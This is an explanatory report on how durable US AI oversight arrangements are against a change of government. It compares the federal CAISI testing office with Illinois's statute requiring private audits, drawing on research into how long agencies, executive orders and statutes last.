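# Political durability of government AI oversight bodies and of laws requiring private audits

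## How oversight bodies and audit laws are created and undone

A government can check the companies building the most capable AI models itself, or it can require them to hire someone else to do it. The United States is trying both. A small federal office that the Biden administration launched tests AI models, and in 2026 states began to enact laws requiring AI companies to pay for independent audits. How well either arrangement withstands a change of government depends largely on what kind of legal act created it and who can undo that act.

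The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train the most capable models. Lawmakers usually identify them by computing power and revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning, and imposes the heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

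An oversight body is a government office that tests, supervises or sets standards for AI developers. The federal one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a branch of the Commerce Department. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes the department's plan for CAISI to be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

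An audit mandate legally requires a company to hire an independent outside party to check its compliance or its safety. Under the Illinois act, the auditor reads the company's unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has followed its own published safety framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that this is a more modest task than judging whether the model is dangerous.

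### What the executive branch can undo by itself

An oversight body is least secure when it rests only on a decision inside a department. A cabinet secretary with general authority over a field can open an office in it and set its name and tasks, and the same secretary or the next one can change any of that in a day. For example, on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced his plan to turn the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in a press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Congress did not vote on the change, and a year later the center still had no formal authorization from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Formal regulations are harder to change, because an agency normally has to give notice and take public comment before it makes or withdraws one.

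An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It has the force of law if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. Any later president can revoke it without Congress's approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example from labor policy. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in January 2009. Each reversal followed a change of party in the White House and came within six weeks of the inauguration.

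An executive order takes effect when the president issues it, without waiting for publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A transition team that wants results on the first day drafts its orders beforehand. But a signed order may not achieve its aim. Obama ordered the first step towards closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility in his first week, and the facility was still open when the Congressional Research Service wrote about it in 2024. A president also cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not provided.

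### Authorization and appropriation

Congress normally creates and funds a federal body through two separate kinds of law. An authorization creates the body and sets its tasks, and it may name a sum that Congress can later spend on it. An appropriation lets the body commit money and pay it out of the Treasury, usually for one year. Saturno (2023) stresses that an authorization supplies no money by itself in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a guide for members of Congress.

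The House draft that FedScoop described in June 2026 illustrates the difference between authorizing and appropriating money. It would have written CAISI into statute, given it a set of duties, and authorized up to $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Even if Congress had passed it, CAISI would have received none of that money until a separate appropriations act provided it. Congress could then have appropriated the full $100 million, part of it, or nothing. A clause authorizing "not less than" a certain amount would not have required Congress to appropriate that amount.

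Congress can also fund something it has never authorized, and the appropriation itself then provides the authority for as long as the money is available. House and Senate rules, which date from 1837 and 1850 respectively, call for authorization to come first, but the Constitution does not require it. In the House, any member can object to an unauthorized item in a general appropriations bill and have it struck out, unless the House has waived such objections in advance. An executive order alone does not count as authorization. An office with no statute of its own may still be safe from objection, because the House accepts a broad grant of authority to the parent agency as sufficient.

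An annual appropriation therefore gives an office a real legal footing, but it expires. Both chambers pass it and the president signs it, so a new president cannot revoke it the way Clinton revoked Bush's order. The federal fiscal year begins on 1 October, and if Congress has not passed the regular spending bills by then, it has to adopt a continuing resolution, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* describes as temporary funding. Opponents can close an office funded only by annual appropriations without repealing anything, because they need only block the majority that its supporters must assemble each year. An agency that gets no money for an activity generally cannot pay for it from funds that Congress meant for something else.

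An authorizing statute stays in force until Congress acts, unless it contains a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date. Such time limits are a fairly modern practice. Saturno cites 1965 testimony in which the head of the federal budget office estimated that 95 percent of programmes had long-term or indefinite authority at the end of the Second World War, and that twenty years later about a third of the budget depended on yearly renewal.

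An agency's statutory duties also remain in force if Congress merely provides too little money, a principle that Saturno traces to an 1886 Supreme Court case. But the office might have no staff to perform those duties. Congress can use the annual spending bill to forbid a particular activity, and where two statutes truly conflict, the later one governs.

### Repealing a federal statute

Repealing an authorizing statute takes a majority in the House of Representatives, a majority in the Senate and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Before the Senate can hold a final vote on most legislation, 60 of the 100 senators must agree to end debate, so 41 can block a bill by refusing, a practice known as the filibuster.

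The party that controls Congress seldom has enough votes to meet all of these thresholds. Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, their largest majority since 2009. That is enough to confirm nominees, pass budget measures and override the Senate's rules, but four short of the 60 votes most bills require. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) put the Democrats at 259 or more House seats. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

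The 60-vote threshold is a Senate rule, and the incoming majority could change it. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, said after his re-election that his caucus would start discussing the matter very soon, according to The New Republic's *The Bar for Chuck Schumer Was Just Raised*. Without the threshold, a statute would lose much of its protection, though not immediately, because President Trump would keep his veto until 2029. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) makes this point about the veto in relation to the whole Democratic programme.

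A party with the presidency, the House and 60 senators could repeal a statute in weeks. Without that combination, opponents of the statute may wait through several elections or have to bargain for votes from the other side. The same obstacles face anyone trying to pass a statute, including one that would make CAISI permanent.

### State statutes and preemption

A state statute comes last in this ranking because a president cannot revoke it and it does not need a federal appropriation. The legislature that passed it can repeal it, normally with the governor's signature, and a court can strike it down if it violates the federal or state constitution.

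State legislatures can move quickly. The Illinois General Assembly's bill record (2026) shows that a state senator filed an amendment setting out the audit law on 19 May 2026. The bill had cleared both chambers by 29 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July, seven weeks after the filing. A repeal could move just as fast. Colorado enacted a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it with a lighter one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original. A state statute is the strongest of the five footings against a new president, but it may well be easier for its own legislature to undo than a federal statute is for Congress, where the Senate's 60-vote rule makes repeal harder.

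Congress can also override, or preempt, a state law that the state wants to keep, because the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023) distinguishes two forms. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law, and implied when courts infer an intention to override it from the structure and purpose of the federal law.

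An earlier edition of the same guide, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), divides implied preemption into field preemption and conflict preemption. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to add their own rules. Conflict preemption applies when nobody can obey both laws at once, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A federal statute with an express preemption clause can still preempt other state laws by implication, so the wording of the clause does not always settle which state laws the statute preempts.

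Federal preemption can be partial. Congress can set a ceiling, which bars states from asking more of companies than federal law does, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. The choice determines whether a state can keep an audit mandate that is stricter than federal law. The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on the subject, originally, in July 2026, had a clause barring new state obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. In November one of its two sponsors proposed turning that clause into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Preemption can also be temporary. The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

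A preemption statute has to clear the same hurdles as any other federal law, including the 60 votes needed in the Senate. Whether the executive branch can preempt state laws without a new statute is disputed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, proposed a statement that some of those laws already conflict with federal rules. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law. The answer depends largely on what Congress has already delegated, since a federal regulation can preempt state law only if a statute gives the agency authority to issue it.

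### The first day of a new administration

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Donald Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). It revoked 78 Biden administration orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. The revocation took effect that day, although the Federal Register did not print the order until 28 January. Congress had no vote on the revocation and received formal notice in a presidential letter of 17 March, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

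The order also shows the limits of a president's own power. One clause preserves any authority that the law grants to a department or its head, and another makes the order subject to the money that Congress has provided. Trump could only start the process of undoing actions that agencies had already taken under Biden's orders, so he told two White House policy directors to review those actions and to rescind or replace them where appropriate. The AI Safety Institute still existed the morning after the order.

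A president who takes office in January 2029 will face the same division of powers.

| What the arrangement rests on | What the president can do alone on the first day | What needs a legislature |
|---|---|---|
| A department's decision | Direct the department to rename, redirect or close the office | Nothing |
| An executive order | Revoke or rewrite it | Nothing |
| An annual appropriation | Announce a budget request that leaves the office out | Repealing this year's funding, or enacting next year's |
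| A federal authorizing statute | Change priorities within the limits of the statute | Abolishing the office or its duties |
| A state audit law | Tell the Justice Department to challenge it in court | Repeal by the state, or preemption by Congress |

CAISI belongs in the upper rows of this table and the Illinois audit law in the bottom one. CAISI is a public office with no statute of its own, while the Illinois requirement relies on private auditors and is set by statute. Because the cases differ in both respects, comparing them can't show whether private audits last longer than public offices. Congress could give a public office a statute. A president could require private audits by executive order, for instance as a condition of selling AI to the government, and the next president could drop the requirement on the first day.

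The question is whether a government office that examines AI developers or a law that requires developers to hire outside auditors is more likely to keep working after the people who created it lose power. Answering it requires working out how much of the difference in durability comes from having a statute and how much comes from who does the examining.

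## What political durability means, and how long agencies, orders and statutes last

An oversight arrangement is politically durable if it still does its work after people who did not create it, and may not want it, have taken over. Politicians who dislike an arrangement seldom need to abolish it to stop it working. Haselswerdt (2014) notes in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* that a later government can repeal or amend a federal programme, underfund it, or cut off its money altogether. Five tests cover most of the ways an arrangement can stop working.

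### Five tests

Legal existence is the easiest to check. The office is still open, or the audit duty is still in force.

Mission is the task an office or law was created to carry out, and it can be lost while the office or law remains. An office created to look for dangerous capabilities in AI models loses its mission if the next government tells the same staff to promote AI exports instead. An audit law loses its mission if an amendment reduces the auditor's job to confirming that the company has filed a document.

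A government oversight body needs staff who can test frontier models, and it competes for them with the companies it tests. When a law requires private audits, the company pays the auditor, so a hostile legislature can't defund the audits. Government staff still have to read the reports and take companies that ignore the law to court, and that work depends on public money.

Control over leadership and publication covers who can dismiss the head of an office and who decides whether its findings are published. If a cabinet secretary can replace the director and withhold an unwelcome test result, the office may keep its budget and task but still be useless to the public. For a private audit, the equivalents are whether the company can drop an auditor it finds too strict and whether anyone outside the company sees the report.

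The last test is whether the arrangement changes what companies do, for example by leading developers to delay a release or fix a fault. This effect is the hardest to measure and probably the most important. Testing for it also keeps a law from scoring well merely because it is weak. A law that requires only what companies already do could last for decades, since nobody has much reason to repeal it.

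### Survival in name and survival in function

A body or law survives in function if it still does the work it was created for, and only in name if it exists but no longer does that work. Most cases are easy to classify, but two kinds are hard.

An agency that gets a new name and a new mission, as the AI Safety Institute did when it became CAISI, is hard to classify. Whether the institute survived the change depends on what its staff now do, and researchers who count agency terminations need a rule for such cases. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the political scientist David Lewis treats an agency as terminated if the government eliminates it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change. A new name alone doesn't count as termination, and neither does moving an agency whole into a larger one. By this rule, CAISI would count as a survivor whatever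 happened to its mission, because its location didn't change.

An agency's work can also continue after the agency is abolished. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry on the remaining functions. In the same period, congressional Republicans targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. The Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its people and work moved to the Geological Survey, which had also been targeted but survived. A count of closed agencies would include both the Bureau of Mines and the National Biological Service, even though the latter's work largely continued.

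The other hard case is a law that is in force but not enforced, as was largely true of New York City's audit requirement for hiring software in its first years. Such a law is durable as measured by legal existence but not by effect. It is still more useful than a repealed law, because a new mayor or attorney general can start enforcing it without new legislation. A public office that has lost its staff takes longer to revive, even if its statute is intact, because it has to hire testers again and rebuild its working relations with the companies.

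### Separating the statute from the private auditor

CAISI and the Illinois audit law differ in their legal basis and in who does the examining. Those two differences allow four combinations, and the United States so far has working examples of only some of them in AI oversight.

| | A public body examines developers | Private auditors examine developers |
|---|---|---|
| With a statute of its own | CAISI, if Congress had passed the June 2026 House draft | The Illinois audit law |
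| Without one | CAISI today | A presidential order requiring audits of companies that sell AI to the government |

CAISI and the Illinois law are in opposite corners of this table. Suppose that a statute adds *s* years to an arrangement's working life, that using private auditors adds *p* years, and that combining the two adds a further *c* years, perhaps because audit firms lobby harder for work that the law guarantees them. If CAISI lasts *T* years, the Illinois law will last *T + s + p + c*. Observing how long both last would reveal only the sum of *s*, *p* and *c*. A ten-year gap could come entirely from the statute or entirely from the private auditors. It could also mean that the statute added fifteen years and private auditing took away five, in which case private auditing would be the less durable form.

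Separating the effect of a statute from the effect of who does the examining requires comparing public bodies with and without statutes (within a column), or public and private examiners with the same legal footing (within a row). Other differences still complicate these comparisons. CAISI is federal, while the Illinois law is subject to state politics, where the governor, the legislature and the regulated companies' lobbyists are all different. Political scientists do have considerable evidence about public bodies, the left-hand column, because the US government has created hundreds of agencies, some by statute and some without one.

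### What a yearly risk adds up to

Studies of political survival usually report a hazard rate, which is the chance that an existing agency, order or programme will end in the coming year. If this risk *h* is the same every year, the share surviving after *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*. After eight years, or two presidential terms, 66 percent survive if the yearly risk is 5 percent, and 17 percent survive if it is 20 percent.

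| Yearly risk of ending | Alive after 4 years | Alive after 8 years | Years until half have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 92 percent | 85 percent | 34 |
| 5 percent | 81 percent | 66 percent | 14 |
| 10 percent | 66 percent | 43 percent | 7 |
| 20 percent | 41 percent | 17 percent | 3 |

These rates are illustrations, and real political risk varies from year to year. An office might face a 2 percent risk in each of seven quiet years and a 30 percent risk in the one year when its opponents take power. Its chance of lasting all eight years is then 61 percent, close to the 66 percent it would have with a steady 5 percent annual risk, but most of the risk falls in a single year. Someone who assessed the office during the quiet years would think it much safer than it was.

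Survival in function is also less likely than survival in name, because it requires more than avoiding abolition. Suppose an office has a 5 percent yearly risk of abolition and a 10 percent yearly risk of losing the money it needs to do its job. If the risks are independent and lost money never comes back, the office has a 66 percent chance of still existing after eight years and a 29 percent chance of still working (0.95 × 0.90, raised to the eighth power). The true chance of it still working would probably be higher, because the same opponents tend to cause both losses and budgets sometimes recover, but it would still be well below 66 percent.

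### How long agencies last

Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* gave scholarly support to the common belief that government agencies almost never end. According to Lewis, only 27 of the 421 agencies Kaufman examined had ended. But Kaufman compared agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed any that the government had created and closed in between. He also sampled only agencies within executive departments, which may last longer than other agencies.

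Lewis instead searched the official *United States Government Manual* for every agency created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies, research institutions and offices too small for the manual to list. Of 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59 percent, although Lewis prints 62. Dividing the 251 endings by the 6,477 agency-years in the main statistical model gives an average risk of about 3.9 percent a year. At that rate, 73 percent of agencies would survive eight years.

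The finding most directly relevant to AI oversight is that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in any given year as those created by executive action. Lewis found this after allowing for war, unemployment, whether the agency was meant to be temporary and whether it had its own line in the budget. If an office created by executive action had a 10 percent risk of ending each year, a statute would cut that risk to 5 percent and raise the office's chance of lasting eight years from 43 to 66 percent. Lewis argues that statutory agencies last longer because ending them requires Congress to act and because they are better placed to win support on the committees that authorize and fund them.

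Some of the difference may come from an agency's existing support rather than from the statute. Congress tends to legislate for agencies that already have broad support, which would protect them anyway, and the model doesn't measure how popular an agency was when it began. Kaufman had also found no difference between agencies created by statute and other agencies. So a statute that barely passed, for an office with little support, might cut its risk of termination by much less than half.

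An agency's hazard rate was also about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The rate roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the presidency. Lewis finds the largest increase, 236 percent, when one party creates an agency while controlling both branches and the other party then takes both. He calculates that such agencies are about 20 percent less likely to last ten years. A new House majority alone made little clear difference.

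From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president, and agencies have been terminated less often under that combination. This should help agencies with a statutory basis more than it helps CAISI, because the protection comes largely from how hard it is to get both branches to agree, and CAISI can be closed without their agreement.

#### The dangerous years

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) argues that an agency's risk of being closed starts near zero, rises, and then falls, rather than being highest at birth and declining as the agency gains allies. In the paper's mathematical model, a politician is unsure how good a new agency is and learns about it mainly from occasional failures and scandals. Closing the agency is costly and almost impossible to reverse, and waiting might bring better information, so the politician waits until the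 bad news outweighs the cost of closure by some margin. The risk is therefore low at first and climbs as failures accumulate. It then falls because the agencies still standing are mostly those that have performed well.

They tested this on Lewis's data after removing temporary agencies and correcting some entries, which left 398 agencies and 227 terminations. The risk of termination rose and then fell, peaking at around five years. A more flexible model, which estimated the risk separately for each year of age, could not establish whether it peaked in year two or year five, but it did show a higher risk in year five than in the first year and several later years. Counting from the AI Safety Institute's opening in late 2023, CAISI will reach that five-year mark shortly before the next president takes office in January 2029, though an average over hundreds of agencies can't show when any one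 of them is most at risk.

Agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was large, contrary to what most people assume. This fits the idea that closing an agency costs money in the short run. The government has to pay for severance, relocation and the handover of programmes, and closure also tends to require favors to the agency's defenders.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that, compared with agencies created by executive order, the yearly risk of termination was about 65 percent lower for agencies created by statute and about 32 percent lower for those created by a department's own order. The second estimate is uncertain because it is only about twice its standard error. It is also surprising, since a department's order is formally the weakest basis of the three. Perhaps offices set up by departments attract less attention than a president's signature projects, which a new president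 looking to undo a predecessor's work would target first. A well-known AI office may not have this advantage, even if a department created it.

### How long executive orders last

Most executive orders outlast the presidents who sign them. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky 2024) examined nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that presidents had never formally revoked 74 percent of them. The chance of revocation during the following presidential term averaged 11 percent, or about 3 percent a year. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. But most revocations came from presidents of the signer's own party, and 29 percent of revocations came from the signer.

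These figures make orders look more durable than they are, because many orders stay on the books long after they stop being useful. In 1986 Ronald Reagan issued a single order revoking more than 360 others, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive.

Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), the earliest large study of how long executive orders last, covers orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. Thrower argues that an order's life depends on features fixed at its signing and on the political climate it later meets. For instance, orders signed under divided government should be more moderate, giving successors less to object to. Thrower's data supported the theory. Lowande and Poznansky corrected errors in the data and got broadly similar results from the original model, but most of the effects shrank or changed direction depending on which control variables they included.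 One reason is that Reagan's one mass revocation accounted for 23 percent of all revocations in the original data. The effect that held up best was disagreement between the president who signed an order and the president who inherited it.

Presidents can also amend or supersede an order instead of revoking it. Thrower's later manuscript, *Between Two Fires*, reports that presidents had changed half of all orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They had revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, with some orders falling into more than one group. They made fewer changes when they faced a hostile Congress or high public disapproval.

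An order is harder to undo if it has already changed something in the world. Lowande and Poznansky distinguish a policy from its outcome. A president can cancel an order to declassify documents, but can't make the published documents secret again. They classed an order as having such lasting outcomes if it released, moved, altered or assigned government property or personnel. Presidents revoked 21 percent of these orders and 30 percent of the rest, which include orders that only set up task forces or ask for recommendations. This suggests that an AI testing office can make its work more durable by publishing results and methods early, since a later president can stop the next report but can't withdraw what other people have already copied.

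In their first years in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders, Barack Obama revoked 9 of Bush's, and Donald Trump revoked 11 of Obama's. According to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*, Trump revoked 91 of Joe Biden's orders in January and February 2025, more than half of the 162 Biden had signed. Trump also ended a policy on federal contractors that Lyndon Johnson had established in 1965 and that had stayed in force through ten later presidencies, including Trump's own first term. If future presidents follow this example, the historical average of 11 percent per term will greatly understate the risk of revocation for any order that the incoming party associates with the previous president, such as Biden's AI order.

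### How long programmes and statutes last

Programmes also remain at risk after they are passed into law. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003, a total of 2,059 according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. They recorded deaths separately from restructurings and also tracked changes in funding, so their work comes closer to measuring survival in function than a count of closed agencies can.

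They found that programmes were most at risk when the party balance in Congress was far from that of the Congress that enacted them. Programmes were cut, altered or ended at a higher rate when control of Congress passed from one party to the other, UChicago News reports, and the number ended rose sharply in the first year of the Reagan administration.

The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that the same research showed a 4 to 5 percent chance each year, during a programme's first decade, that it will end or change into something else. At 5 percent a year, a third of programmes would end or change in this way within eight years. That is a high rate for programmes backed by an act of Congress, though it includes changes that their supporters may have wanted.

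Even if a statute is never repealed, amendments may change it a great deal. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied why some major laws keep their original terms while Congress soon strengthens or weakens others. They point to conditions when a law is enacted, particularly divided government and the political distance between the House and the Senate. They argue that complicated laws are more likely to change because legislators can't foresee their effects, and that divisive laws are more likely to change because they give later majorities a reason to revisit them. An AI audit law is almost bound to be complicated, because it regulates a technology that changes within months and relies on a profession of AI auditors that barely exists yet.

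Laws probably outlast executive orders on average, as Thrower argues, but the raw percentages do not prove it, because researchers have counted revoked orders, closed agencies and altered programmes by different rules over different periods. Most old orders deal with routine administrative matters and no one bothers to revoke them, so a yearly risk of 3 percent for orders and 5 percent for programmes does not mean that an executive order is safer. Lewis's finding that statutory agencies face half the risk of other agencies is better evidence, because it compares agencies with agencies.

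### Why some arrangements last

An agency's opponents often help write the law that creates it. In a 1989 essay, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, Terry Moe argued that this explains much of what looks like bad design in American government. An agency's supporters expect to lose power, so they specify its duties in detail to keep future opponents from redirecting it. Its opponents have enough votes to demand concessions, and they ask for features that will weaken it, such as divided authority, slow procedures and many chances to appeal. The resulting agency may be hard to abolish and also hard to run.

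Lewis doubts that such insulation achieves much. If politicians can close agencies as often as the record suggests, rules about an agency's structure protect it only while it exists. Lewis suggests that precise statutory duties or budget arrangements may bind future governments more firmly.

Concessions that help a law pass can also make it less likely to last. Scheffler (2024) describes this conflict in the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Obama signed in March 2010. To win enough votes, legislators accepted terms that left parts of the law vulnerable. Significant sections are no longer in effect, and courts came close to striking down the whole act more than once. Supporters of an AI oversight statute would make the same trade if they accepted a sunset clause or a small budget to get it passed.

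In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if, after enactment, it breaks up the coalition that opposed it and leads people to make investments they would lose if it were undone. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, the carriers rebuilt their routes and business plans around free competition, which made a return to regulation impractical. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes but gave no organized group a stake in keeping them closed, and later Congresses opened new ones.

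Political scientists call this process policy feedback. The classic example, which Lowande and Poznansky also use, is Social Security, whose tens of millions of beneficiaries defend it at every election.

The best theoretical case for private audits is that a mandate creates paying work for a new industry, whose firms will have money and a motive to defend the law. Civil servants in a public testing office can't lobby or donate to campaigns in the same way. But audit firms depend on the developers for their fees, so they may defend the mandate while accepting changes that make the audits cheaper and less strict. The law would then survive mainly in name, though it would still support an industry. A public office can also gain defenders, such as companies that value a government test result when they sell to cautious customers.

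Policies can also fail without a vote, through what Jacob Hacker calls policy drift. Drift occurs when politicians leave a rule as it is while circumstances change, which alters the rule's effect but not its text. Opponents of a policy can usually block an update much more easily than they can pass a repeal. For example, Congress set the federal minimum wage in dollars, so inflation reduces its value every year that Congress does not raise it.

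AI law is unusually open to drift. If developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the Illinois act unless the legislature changes its computing threshold. Drift can also widen the act's reach, as cheaper computing pushes smaller companies' models over the threshold. A public office with broad discretion can revise its tests as the technology changes, without waiting for a legislature, but a hostile director can use the same discretion to make the tests ineffective. Precise statutory duties protect an office from its opponents but expose it to drift.

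### Where the evidence runs out for AI oversight

The agency studies leave out offices like CAISI, so nobody can look up the normal lifespan of a technical office inside a standards institute. Lewis excluded research institutions and any office too small to appear in the government manual. He suspected that agencies with few employees are easier to close, but his proxy for size, whether an agency had a separate line in the budget, showed only a weak effect, so the question remains open.

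The large studies all concern the federal government, and none covers private audit duties. They offer some evidence on whether a statute helps a public body last, but no direct evidence on whether private examiners make oversight last longer. The nearest evidence on that question is the history of particular audit laws in fields such as finance, which can be traced in detail but includes few cases.

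Another gap is that Carpenter and Lewis count an agency as alive until it formally closes, even though they acknowledge that budget cuts can leave it effectively dead. They argue that such cases are rare and that deep cuts often come before a formal termination. That may hold for large twentieth-century agencies, but it is less reassuring for an office that depends on a few dozen specialists who could earn far more at the companies they test.

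The record of AI oversight is still too short to fill these gaps. CAISI has lasted almost two years since the change of president. An office with a 5 percent yearly risk of ending would survive two years 90 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent risk would do so 64 percent of the time. CAISI's survival so far is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. The Illinois law has not yet been through a change of government.

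## The US AI Safety Institute under two administrations

In the autumn of 2023, the Biden administration ordered AI developers to report to the government and separately opened an office that tested their models with their agreement. Trump ended the reporting requirement within hours of his inauguration in January 2025, but the testing office, now called CAISI, is still open.

### A reporting duty and a testing office

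Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, according to the US Code note reproduced by Counsel Stack. Its requirements for companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from companies for national defense. Biden instructed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold Illinois later used in its audit law. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Each company had to describe its training plans, explain how it protected the model from theft, and submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

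The reports went to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is mainly an export control office. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a regulation that would have made them quarterly. It had not finished the regulation when Biden left office, so the reporting requirement still depended on the president's order.

The order did not mention an AI safety institute. The Commerce Department set one up inside NIST in November 2023, at Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute could not compel companies to do anything. Its legal basis was the department's general authority over NIST and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which gave NIST a standing role in AI standards but did not create an office to test frontier models.

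In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published both evaluations before the end of the year. The US institute also had a consortium of outside organizations, with about 200 members at its launch in 2024 and later about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST released no records of the consortium's meetings or results, so it is hard to know what the members did.

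Biden divided the testing work in a national security memorandum in October 2024. The institute became the government's main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was assigned to test in secret how well models could carry out cyberattacks. Both assignments reappeared under Trump.

### What ended in January 2025

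The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's order, calling it "dangerous" and accusing it of hindering innovation, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Trump revoked the order on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148. A later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which Trump issued three days after the revocation, on 23 January. Executive Order 14179 told officials to look for actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy.

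The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports under the Defense Production Act. Developers no longer had a continuing duty under that instruction to report large training runs, model security or red-team results to the federal government, and cluster owners no longer had to report their computing power. The revocation also removed the order that the proposed regulation was meant to carry out. The Act itself did not change, so a later president could try to restore the reporting with another order.

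Trump's revocation of the order ended the part of the federal scheme that bound companies, but the part that relied on their cooperation remained. The AI Safety Institute lost no powers, since it had never received the reports. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and the money Congress had set aside for it did not depend on the order. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a widely used voluntary guide for companies, also stayed in place because Congress had asked for it in the 2020 act.

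The institute lost people, including its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who left in early February 2025. Later that month Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees, who are usually recent hires and have little job protection. The institute had many of them because it was little more than a year old. NIST eventually dismissed far fewer, but for several weeks the institute's testers had reason to look for other work, and AI companies would gladly have hired them. NIST itself had only an acting director, Craig Burkhardt, from January 2025 until Arvind Raman took over on 30 June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Arvind Raman Begins as NIST Director*.

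### The first renaming

Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. In a statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. The new mission was narrower than the old institute's in some ways and broader in others.

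The Biden-era institute's mission was to advance the science and practice of AI safety across a broad range of risks, including those to national security, public safety and individual rights. The current mission, published under the center's latest name on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, omits individual rights. It calls for evaluators to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Under that wording, an evaluator could still study loss of control over AI agents, at least after a case had occurred, but work on a danger that nobody had yet demonstrated would be harder to justify.

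Lutnick also gave the center jobs that the institute had not had. It assesses foreign adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and political influence, follows the international competition in AI, and represents the United States abroad in opposing what the department considers unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the US economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Of these, only secure deployment clearly has room for checking whether an American model is dangerous.

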